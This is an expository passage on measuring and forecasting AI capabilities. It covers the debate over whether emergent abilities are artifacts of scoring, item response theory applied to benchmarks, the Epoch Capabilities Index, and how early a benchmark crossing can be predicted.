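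The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28–47%. The doubling time is less sensitive because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the time between doublings. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the doubling time.

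### Abilities that small models seemed to lack

The longest debate about all-or-nothing scoring is over emergent abilities in language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) described tasks on which models score about as well as guessing until they pass some size, then score well above it. They argued that researchers could not have predicted these abilities by extending the trend from smaller models.

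"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists dozens of abilities that appeared suddenly as models grew. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero even as training computation grew by several orders of magnitude. Scores then jumped at 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Adding four- and five-digit numbers required the 175-billion-parameter model. Some techniques showed the same pattern. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering worked better than asking for the answer alone only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more.

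People can easily misread a flat stretch, as happened with the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design or training method might be at fault, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance without that design change.

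Wei and colleagues noted that exact-match marking could make many small improvements look like a sudden one. For six of the tasks, they also measured the models' *loss*, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the correct text. Loss improved even among small models whose scores were flat. But they thought all-or-nothing marking was at best part of the explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice.

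In arithmetic, at least, the need to get every digit right explains much of the apparent leap in performance. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites results in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, the success rate per digit is the cube root of these figures, or 22%, 43% and 93%. The log-odds of getting a digit right then rise by 0.9 for each doubling in size between the first two models and by 0.8 between the last two. Three points can't establish a trend, but these fit steady progress quite well. The leap also looks larger because there is no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

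### Rescoring the same answers

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), made this argument in general form. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or short strings of digits. Researchers had repeatedly found that the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. For a model with *N* parameters, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote

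loss = (N/c)^α

where *c* is a constant and α is negative. The chance of getting one token right is e^(−loss), so the chance of getting all *n* tokens right is about e^(−n × loss). The invented numbers below show what happens to a five-token answer as the loss falls by a factor of about three at each row.

| Loss per token | Chance that one token is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number wrong |
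|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 0.00003% | 4.8 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.7% | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 74% | 22% | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

Between the first two rows, the model goes from getting almost every token wrong to getting more than a third right, but its exact-match score barely rises above zero. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that errors on different tokens are not independent, but argued that assuming independence still reproduced the shape of the published jumps.

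The researchers tested the idea by having four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact-match scoring, the models showed the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. Because the outputs were the same, the difference must have come from the scoring.

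They also generated more test questions. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right scores zero on a hundred-question test about 90% of the time, so a test that short usually can't distinguish it from a model with no ability. With enough questions, every model scored above chance on both tasks, even under exact-match scoring. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^n predicts.

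"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tests. At most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred measures showed possible emergence. Over 92% of the cases that a researcher had labelled emergent by hand used either exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only if the model assigns the right option the highest probability. How strongly this suggests that scoring matters depends on what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two measures, because a widely used measure would account for many cases even if scoring had no effect.

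The multiple-choice grade involves no chain of steps, but a model still gets no credit for shifting probability towards the right option until that option overtakes the others. This partly answers Wei and colleagues' point about classification tasks. The jumps disappeared for Google's LaMDA models when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

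Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image-processing networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of abrupt abilities. One set of networks compressed and rebuilt small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the same networks seemed to acquire the skill suddenly. Other networks got steadily better at classifying handwritten characters as they grew, but their performance appeared to jump when the researchers gave credit only for getting every character in a set right.

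These experiments show that scoring can create a jump, and the arithmetic results show that it did so in a prominent case, but neither shows that scoring creates every jump. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some of the reported abrupt abilities were mirages, and they accepted that some abilities might truly appear abruptly.

### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

Berti and colleagues think that even the arithmetic case is weaker than it looks. They point out that edit distance is an odd measure of arithmetic. If a model gives 4237 + 5487 as 2724 instead of 9724, its answer is only one edit from correct but is off by 7,000. They also object that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the results with extra test data on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from 10% to 100% looks modest.

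The objection about edit distance is fair if the aim is to measure skill at arithmetic. It matters less if the aim is to find out whether small models were improving, since a model that gets more digits right has learned something. The dispute over the axis is partly about what "emergent" means. On the logarithmic plot, the rise follows a regular curve that starts among the small models. The number of correct answers still jumps, as Berti and colleagues say, but p^n explains the jump.

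Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) made a more direct challenge in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them repeatedly during training. They plotted scores against the loss on the training text rather than against model size. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well.

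On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Those four were two multiple-choice exams, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with continuous measures. The probability that the models gave to the right option also stayed flat until the same loss. The Brier score improved earlier, but it was no better than a model would get by giving all four options equal probability, and a model can improve that far just by becoming less confident in wrong answers. So the tipping point does not come from counting only the top choice. The researchers did not rescore the word problems, where a single wrong step can spoil the answer, so this result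 may not extend to chained tasks.

Experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest that part of a sudden jump on a multiple-choice exam may come from learning how the questions work rather than from learning law or chemistry. They took a small language model, reset its final layers and trained it further on a mixture of news text and exam questions, repeating this 80 times from different random starting points. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group of runs scored near zero because the models did not answer in the required format. The other group scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. A version three times the size scored around or above that level in every run.

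Their addition experiment bears more directly on p^n. They trained up to 200 small networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They scored the networks by the loss on whichever token each handled worst, a continuous counterpart of exact match that avoids a threshold. The results still fell into two groups. If digits failed independently at a rate that improved smoothly, the results should have been spread along a range. It seems that each network either learned a method that works for longer numbers or did not. Its errors therefore had a shared cause, which p^n does not account for because it treats each step as independent.

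Berti and colleagues review further evidence on both sides. In 2025, Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and found abrupt changes in how much models learned from them, both as the models grew and as the share of biographies rose. These changes appeared in the loss itself. The same year, Sun and Wang analysed two collections of publicly available models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. These findings are compatible because a benchmark combines many questions and a large collection combines models with different training, so sharp changes in particular skills can average out to a gradual trend.

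### The result that users care about

Even where a smoother measure removes the jump, the all-or-nothing score may be the better measure. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that, for general AI capabilities, "we ultimately care about the nonlinear metric". For a customer who needs a working program, one with three wrong lines may be worth little more than one with thirty. How useful a model is, and therefore how people use it, depends on whether it gets the whole task right.

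The paper adds that focusing on smooth measures may be a form of hindsight, because researchers see a jump and then look for a measure that would have revealed the progress beforehand. Some tasks, such as writing code that passes its tests, have no obvious smooth substitute. Even when a finer measure exists, forecasting the useful result from it is a further problem. Schaeffer and colleagues had allowed for this objection when they wrote that the best measure arguably depends on human preferences.

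But the paper notes that the jump was no more than 50 percentage points in most reported cases of emergence. A search of the literature found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90% in one step up in scale. These included GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a test that people had chosen because language models did unusually badly on it. Both steps involved roughly ten times as much training computation or more. Such cases may be rare because going from 10% to 90% on a long task requires cutting the error rate per step by a factor of about 22, and one new model seldom improves that much.

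### The dispute in 2026

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, finds each side partly right. The choice of measure explains some reported cases of emergence, but researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal workings during a single training run. A smooth average can hide such transitions. If a model learns thousands of separate skills, each abruptly but at different times, its overall loss can still fall gradually.

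Conversely, behaviour can change abruptly while the mechanism behind it develops slowly. The clearest example is *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. Researchers analysed small networks that had learned to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 gives 2. They found that the part of the network that carries out the general method had been growing throughout the long period when scores on new examples were near chance. Scores rose once that part was complete and the memorised answers had faded.

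Some researchers think performance curves cannot settle whether an ability is emergent. According to Berti and colleagues, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argued in 2025 that emergence, as physicists and biologists use the word, requires a new and simpler mechanism inside the system that explains its behaviour. Neither a jump in a score nor a smooth curve is enough to show whether such a mechanism exists. Researchers have found them for only a few of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues listed. For most of the others, nobody has yet checked whether anything inside the model changed as abruptly as its score.

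## Benchmarks made of many questions

A system can go abruptly from failing a question to answering it correctly, while its score on a test of many questions climbs slowly. How fast the score climbs depends mostly on how much the questions differ in difficulty.

### One threshold for each question

Suppose skill and question difficulty are measured on the same scale, and a system correctly answers every question below its skill level and no others. Its score is then the share of questions below that level. Imagine two tests of 100 questions each, with difficulties spread evenly from 9.5 to 10.5 on the narrow test and from 0 to 20 on the wide one.

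| Skill | Score on the narrow test | Score on the wide test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 25% |
| 9 | 0% | 45% |
| 9.6 | 10% | 48% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 10.4 | 90% | 52% |
| 11 | 100% | 55% |
| 15 | 100% | 75% |

A system that starts at zero and gains one unit a year reaches 50% on both tests after ten years. On the narrow test, it scores zero for nine and a half years, then goes from 10% to 90% in under ten months. On the wide test, the same rise takes 16 years, with equal gains each year.

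The response curve for a benchmark of many questions is a running total of the questions in order of difficulty, so it may not be a smooth S. If half the questions were easy and half were hard, with none in between, the score would rise, stall at 50% and rise again while skill grew steadily. Someone who looked during the stall might conclude that progress had stopped.

A video game at a fixed difficulty resembles the narrow test because every attempt is roughly equally hard. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months, the best AI models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty.

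*A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off in writing a 1,000-question test. If the questions are about equally hard, the test can detect small differences between models near that level, but almost none elsewhere. If their difficulty varies a lot, the test works over a wide range of ability, but its results are noisier because few questions are useful at any one level.

### Item response theory

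Real systems miss some easy questions and get some hard ones right. Item response theory allows for this. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a guide from a research group that tracks AI progress, the theory comes from educational testing, where it makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams. It replaces each sharp threshold with a logistic curve:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

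Here θ is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. The question's *discrimination*, *a*, sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes that difficulty. When *a* = 1, this is the chess formula with a question in place of the grandmaster. As *a* grows, the curve turns back into a sharp threshold.

The width of the crossing for the whole test depends on how blurred each threshold is and how far apart the thresholds lie. If every question has *a* = 1 and the same difficulty, the score takes 4.4 units of ability to go from 10% to 90%. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, it takes about 8.8 units, and with a standard deviation of 10 it takes about 26. Perfectly sharp thresholds would reduce the last figure only to 25.6. On a test with widely varied questions, we can therefore learn almost nothing from the total score about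 whether a system learns each answer suddenly or gradually.

Most published AI results give the share of correct answers rather than an ability estimate from item response theory. That share treats every question as equally informative. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that the two approaches can disagree. Two models with the same share of correct answers can receive different ability estimates if they missed questions with different discriminations.

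Jo and Wilson also doubt that the theory suits AI systems without changes. The theory assumes that, for a given ability, errors are random and independent across questions, but AI models often fail systematically when someone rewords a question, changes its format or adds a distraction. A different wording might then shift many answers in the same direction, and this would affect the score most near parity, where the response curve is steepest.

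### Guessing and faulty questions

A test has a *floor*, the range of skill in which nearly everyone scores at the bottom, and a *ceiling*, the range in which nearly everyone scores at the top. The bottom need not be 0%, nor the top 100%. Psychologists' models of testing include a guess probability *g*, the chance of answering correctly without the necessary skill, and a slip probability *s*, the chance of answering wrongly despite having it. If both are the same for every question, the expected score is

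g + (1 − g − s) × p

where *p* is the score that the logistic curve would give without guesses and slips. On an exam with four options per question and a 10% slip rate, scores run from 25% to 90%.

Guessing makes early progress harder to detect. On a four-choice exam, a model that can answer 3% of the questions and guesses the rest scores about 27% on average, ignoring slips. That is only two points more than a model that guesses every answer. With 100 questions, luck typically moves the score by about four points.

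Faulty questions lower the highest score that even a perfect solver can get. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 43% for the first version of FrontierMath's three easier tiers and 40% for its hardest tier. If faulty questions never gave credit for correct work, a flawless mathematician would have scored 57% on the easier tiers. A model that scored 50% would have been close to that maximum, but an observer who didn't know about the faults might have thought it was only halfway there.

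Before comparing benchmarks, Epoch AI rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero and the highest possible score as one. A raw score of 40% on a four-option exam becomes 20%. This works only if somebody has measured the error rate, and often nobody has. When Epoch AI published eight reviews of benchmarks in October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that one benchmark was graded "Verified" and three "Flawed", and that there was too little information to judge the other four.

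### Putting 38 benchmarks on one scale

Ho and colleagues, mostly at Epoch AI, applied the same formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Results for individual questions are unavailable for many benchmarks, but total scores are easy to find. In this version, a model's capability replaces ability, and a benchmark's slope replaces discrimination. The slope is lower when the benchmark's questions vary more in difficulty.

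Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all the possible pairings of models and benchmarks. Models tested on several benchmarks make up for many of the missing scores, because their results link the difficulty of one benchmark to that of another. If a model scores 50% on one benchmark and 12% on another, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1, the second is two units harder. Another model that was tested only on the harder benchmark and scored 50% should then score 88% on the easier one. Because these links matter so much, the researchers left out every model with three scores or fewer.

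The fitting program starts with every capability and difficulty at zero and every slope at one. It then adjusts them together to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty for extreme values. To fix the scale, the researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense in reading sentences, to zero and its slope to one. A one-unit gain in capability therefore multiplies a model's odds of success on WinoGrande by 2.7.

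On this scale, GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The estimated gain at the frontier, meaning the best models at the time of their release, is 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Repeatedly dropping random benchmarks gave a median estimate of 0.54, and adding the sparse results from before 2023 lowered the estimate to 0.42.

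In that longer series, Ho and colleagues estimate the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1, yet many people were less impressed by the later step. The researchers suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made that step feel smaller, but warn that the estimates for early models are especially unreliable.

The data support a flat–steep–flat pattern but don't show that the curve is exactly logistic. The researchers also tried a straight ramp that stops at 0% and 100%, which explained 87% of the variation in scores, against 86% for the logistic curve. The difference matters most for weak models. A model below the bottom of the ramp scores exactly zero, so its score doesn't give even a faint early sign of improvement.

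Describing each model with a single number is a larger simplification. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the method explained an average of 71% of the variation. Some errors had a pattern. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a programming benchmark, as did Google's Gemini models at working out where a photograph was taken.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the simplification. The study ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Among the capability benchmarks, tests with different labels, such as "reasoning" and "knowledge", often produced rankings as similar as those from tests that shared a label. Rankings on safety benchmarks agreed much less, even when the tests were supposed to measure the same thing.

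Using a single scale for capability fails more clearly when people are ranked alongside AI models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the reverse pattern. No single scale can rank both groups correctly on both tests.

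### From slopes to years

The crossing covers about 4.4 units of log-odds, so it takes 4.4/slope units of capability. At 0.55 units a year,

crossing time = 4.4 / (0.55 × slope) ≈ 8 / slope years

WinoGrande, with a slope of one, would take eight years. A benchmark with a slope of four would take two.

Epoch AI now publishes capability estimates as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the same formula on a different scale. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Those models are 0.84 units apart in Ho and colleagues' estimates, so one of their units equals about 24 index points, and 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year. The conversion is rough because the index draws on more data.

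Epoch AI gives WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4 points, but different slopes. WeirdML, which asks models to write machine-learning programs for unusual problems, has a slope of 0.08 per point, and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. WeirdML is thus a real example of the wide test, and ARC-AGI of the narrow one. A model at 140 points should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. In Ho and colleagues' units the slopes are about 1.9 and 5, so the crossing should take about 4.2 years on WeirdML and 1.6 years on ARC-AGI.

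The speed of a crossing is easiest to see on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for an American school mathematics competition. Epoch AI lists the following scores.

| Release | Model | Score | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 1% | 126 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 130 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1-405B | 10% | 128 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 47% | 137 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 73% | 141 |
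| April 2025 | o3 | 84% | 144 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 91% | 150 |

A logistic curve through the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 has a slope of about 0.25 per point, or 6 in the original units. With that slope, the formula gives a crossing time of about 16 months. The best score went from 10% to 91% in a little over 12 months. This comparison is only a weak test of the formula, because the slope comes from the same scores, which are also used to calculate the index. It mainly tests the assumed rate of progress, which was too low for that year.

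The S-curve accounts for only part of the apparent suddenness in the table, because the models also began improving faster. The best score rose by 6 percentage points in the 15 months to June 2024 and by 84 in the next 14 months, while the index rose by about 4 points in the first period and 20 in the second. Much of the early progress had little effect on the score because it fell on the flat part of the curve. With a slope of 0.25, the same index gain would have added some 26 percentage points in the middle of the curve. The faster progress then coincided with the steep part. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change of pace to April 2024.

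Models reached high scores about as quickly on two other mathematics benchmarks. GSM8K, the set of math word problems, came out in October 2021, and GPT-4 scored 92% on it 17 months later. The scores of LLaMA-7B (11%) and GPT-4 imply a slope of 0.15 per index point and a full crossing of 2.2 years, but the best models may already have been well above 10% when the benchmark came out. On FrontierMath's easier tiers, o3-mini scored 11% in January 2025, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports 87% for a model released 16 months later. Epoch AI replaced the faulty first version of the test between those two results, so they are not strictly comparable.

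These times fit Epoch AI's estimate that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models come close to the top score. However, the sample is biased, because Epoch AI prefers benchmarks that models have not yet saturated, and people may stop reporting scores on tests that no longer distinguish between models. A test on which scores rise slowly, such as WeirdML, would take almost four years even at the faster recent rate of 14 index points a year.

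### What scores near 0% and 100% conceal

GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, and Ho and colleagues expect that o1 and o3 would both score nearly perfectly on WinoGrande. Epoch AI adds that models improve too quickly to spend long in the middle range of scores on any one benchmark, where results are informative, so a single benchmark cannot show long-run trends.

Benchmark scores become less precise measures of capability well before they reach their limit. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates how closely a result on FrontierMath's hardest tier determines a model's place on the index. A score of 50% implies 161.6 points, give or take 0.75, while 95% implies 176, give or take 4. The margin grows because the logistic curve is only about a fifth as steep at 95% as at 50%, so the same random error in a score corresponds to about five times as many index points. Both margins assume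 equal noise along the whole curve, but in practice scores vary less near the ends, so the margin at 95% is too wide.

Ho and colleagues also warn that the method tends to overestimate the difficulty of new, hard benchmarks, where nearly all scores lie on the flat part of the curve. Such scores are weak evidence of difficulty. If the best model scores 2%, its log-odds are about −3.9. With a slope of 1, the benchmark's difficulty is 3.9 units above the model's capability, and at 0.55 units a year its successors would need seven years to reach 50%. With a slope of 4, the gap is about one unit, and they would need less than two years. Scores from weaker models could in principle distinguish these cases, since they should fall off faster on the steeper benchmark, but most would round to zero.

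Epoch AI's index now includes a model only if at least four of the model's rescaled scores lie between 10% and 90%. This rule keeps the index from placing a model using only scores near the floor or ceiling, but it cannot show how hard a benchmark is when every model still fails it.

### The index in late 2026

The index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI has also replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. For example, the 90% range for GPT-5.5 Pro is 159 to 165. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this change gives the uncertainty estimates a better basis.

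Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. Whether a point means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale is partly a matter of convention.

In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 points. The earlier trend predicted about 168 for that date, with a 90% range of 164 to 174, so the new model scored at the top of the range.

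Claude Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, which came out 15 months earlier. On a benchmark where GPT-5 scored 10%, that gain would raise the score to about 94% if the benchmark had ARC-AGI's slope, but to only 43% if it had WeirdML's.

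## How far ahead the crossing can be seen

A model that succeeds at a task 3% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of failing 100 attempts in a row. So if researchers see no successes in 100 attempts, they can rule out a success rate much above 3%, but they can't tell whether the model is nowhere near succeeding or only 1.3 units of log-odds below the start of the crossing.

### The price of detecting slow progress

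The chess program that starts 800 points behind a grandmaster gains 50 points in its first year, which lifts its expected score from 0.99% to 1.32%. If a tester ignores draws and accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there (the significance level) and a 20% risk of missing one that is (80% power), detecting that gain takes about 17,000 games at each rating. At parity, where a 50-point gain lifts the score from 50% to 57%, it takes about 760 games at each rating.

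For a small gain of δ units of log-odds, the number of games at each rating is roughly

15.7 / (p(1 − p)δ²)

where *p* is the win rate and 15.7 follows from the chosen significance and power. Far below parity, 1 − *p* is almost 1, so halving the win rate doubles the number of games. The tester always needs to see roughly the same number of wins, a little under 200 in this example, and a program that wins one game in a hundred takes a long time to supply them.

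### Measures that move earlier

Partial credit makes progress visible earlier when a task has many steps. On a hundred-step task, a system that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 0.003% of its attempts, and a system at 95% finishes 0.6%. Someone who counts only finished tasks will probably see no difference. But the first system completes an average of 9 steps before its first mistake, and the second completes 19.

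For questions with a single answer, researchers can track the probability that a model gives to the right one. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, using 16 small models to predict the accuracy of two larger ones that took 100 times as much compute to train as all the small models together. They fitted one curve to predict the loss on correct answers from model size and amount of training data, and a second, S-shaped curve to predict accuracy from that loss. On four multiple-choice tests, the predictions were within about two percentage points of the larger models' accuracy. On four others the average error was 6.9 points, and both large models beat the prediction for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, by more than ten. The researchers left out two tests on which the small models' scores did not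 rise steadily, so these results cover only tasks on which the small models had begun to improve.

The question format also mattered. The skill of naming the letter of the right option appeared only at several billion parameters, but Bhagia and colleagues could track progress from much smaller sizes by comparing the probabilities a model assigned to the text of each answer.

A more laborious remedy is to have the model answer each question many times. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) sampled answers to each question until one or two were right, or until they had sampled 100,000. By dividing successes by attempts, they could measure success rates as low as one in 100,000, which an ordinary test would have recorded as zero. On several tasks these rates rose steadily with model size, along the same kind of curve that Schaeffer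 and colleagues had derived for answers of several tokens.

Hu and colleagues used models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict that a model with 2.4 billion would solve 5.987% of a set of programming problems. It solved 5.990%, making this the most accurate of four such predictions. The least accurate was for a task of naming films from emoji, where they predicted 0.31% and the actual result was 0.26%. That forecast is still useful because a hundred-question test would usually have missed the skill.

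The method did less well on eight tasks that test whether a model can pick up an unusual pattern from examples. On five, success rose faster and faster compared with that curve. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models had no successes even after 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues proved that a chain of necessary steps cannot cause this kind of acceleration, because the hardest step eventually limits the overall success rate. Having several ways to solve a problem can cause it, because the fastest-improving one eventually accounts for most successes. Their only evidence that this happens inside language models is that the resulting curve fits well, and they did not try to predict performance on these tasks in advance. Repeated sampling also reveals little on multiple-choice questions, because random guessing soon produces a right answer.

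A single-attempt score near zero can also hide an ability that anyone with enough computing time could use. A system that succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates success over 10,000 attempts from dozens to hundreds of samples, partly by giving each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far. It could not measure single-attempt success rates below 0.01%, and it notes that leading AI companies need predictions for several orders of magnitude more attempts.

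A tester can also make the task easier. The chess program that trails the grandmaster by 800 points is level with some weaker player. Detecting a 50-point gain takes 760 games at each rating against that player, compared with 17,000 against the grandmaster. But somebody must know how far the weaker player is from the grandmaster, on a scale that holds for programs as well as people, and Sonas's doubts about the spacing of computer ratings apply here.

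Plotting results in log-odds turns the S-curve into a straight line, which a forecaster can extend to parity. But the line is unreliable if the test has too few successes. One success in 100 attempts is compatible with any rate from 0.03% to 5.4%. That range spans 5.4 units of log-odds, more than the whole crossing. Ten successes in 1,000 attempts narrow it to about 1.4 units.

Suppose the program plays 1,000 games against the grandmaster in year 0 and another 1,000 in year 4, and gets exactly the expected score each time. A line through the two results correctly puts parity 12 years later. But the 95% range for that forecast is about 7 to 34 years, even though the tester knows the shape of the curve and the program improves at a constant rate.

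### Extrapolating from weaker models

AI researchers have tested such forecasts by hiding the results of stronger models, fitting a curve to the weaker ones and measuring how far it misses. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) describes one such test by David Owen, which covered 11 model designs in 36 sizes. Across a tenfold rise in training computation, an S-curve missed aggregate scores by an average of 6 percentage points. Owen's 2024 paper on the same work gives an average of 18 points for single tasks. Over half of those tasks had errors below 10%, so a minority of very large errors accounts for much of that average. The method also needed scores to have started rising, because a steep rise is hard to predict from models that all score near the bottom.

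In an earlier test, a single task's past improvement did not predict its later improvement. *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 forum post, tested whether the tasks that improved most from a small model to one with 7 billion parameters also improved most from there to one with 280 billion. The correlation was zero, and a similar comparison for other models gave much the same result. An S-curve would explain part of this, because a task whose score has just risen sharply may be close to its ceiling, while one whose score hasn't changed may be about to rise. Converting the scores to log-odds should correct for that, but the correlation was still zero.

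Commenters on the post blamed the zero correlation on small tests, models still scoring at the level of guessing, and the use of only two increases in model size. The post's author answered that pure noise would make the correlation negative, since a lucky score tends to be followed by a worse one. Another commenter pointed out that a real trend and the noise could then have roughly cancelled out to give zero. There were too few models to tell whether this had happened.

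Predictions improved when researchers used more models. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected 77 models from 21 families for *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They predicted performance from a measure of skill based on each model's scores on common benchmarks, instead of from training computation. They tested this on four of the tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. Success on all four followed a smooth S-curve, and the researchers could often use models that scored only slightly above chance to predict where it would rise. Their predictions for stronger models were typically off by 6 to 11 percentage points, compared with 11 to 35 when they used training computation alone.

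Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, and the predictions held up well. They also predicted GPT-4's results as an agent from weaker models. These results are encouraging for predicting a crossing, but the method still relied on scores slightly above chance, and easier benchmarks had to supply the information that the hard task did not.

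Forecasts of this kind fail when training methods change. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 models to estimate the score that only 2% of models exceed at each amount of training computation. These limits also followed S-curves. On four of six benchmarks, curves fitted to one period held for the next, and the share of newer models above the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 2%.

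On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the limit for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. The comparison holds model size fixed but not computation, so longer training may account for part of the rise. Even so, someone who had fitted a curve to the early models would have concluded that models of this size could solve almost none of these problems.

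### Forecasts for agents, and the results

In early 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues predicted benchmark scores for specific dates in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They measured skill by Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people pick the better of two models' answers. They extended the best models' ratings in a straight line over time, then used an S-curve to convert ratings into benchmark scores. In tests on past data, the typical error was 9.5 points, though some of those tests covered forecasts only two months ahead.

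For January 2026 they forecast 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, if developers gave the model the best available tools and prompts. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, they forecast 66% and the result was 82%. RE-Bench is a set of seven machine-learning research problems on which a score of 1 matches human experts. They forecast 0.73 and the result was 1.13, from a run on five of the seven problems. Their best guess for reaching 1 had been December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033.

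So one forecast was somewhat too high and two were clearly too low. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that most of their data predated reasoning models and that progress might be faster than forecast. The method's assumption that skill would keep rising at its old rate was riskier than its use of an S-curve.

### What people expected

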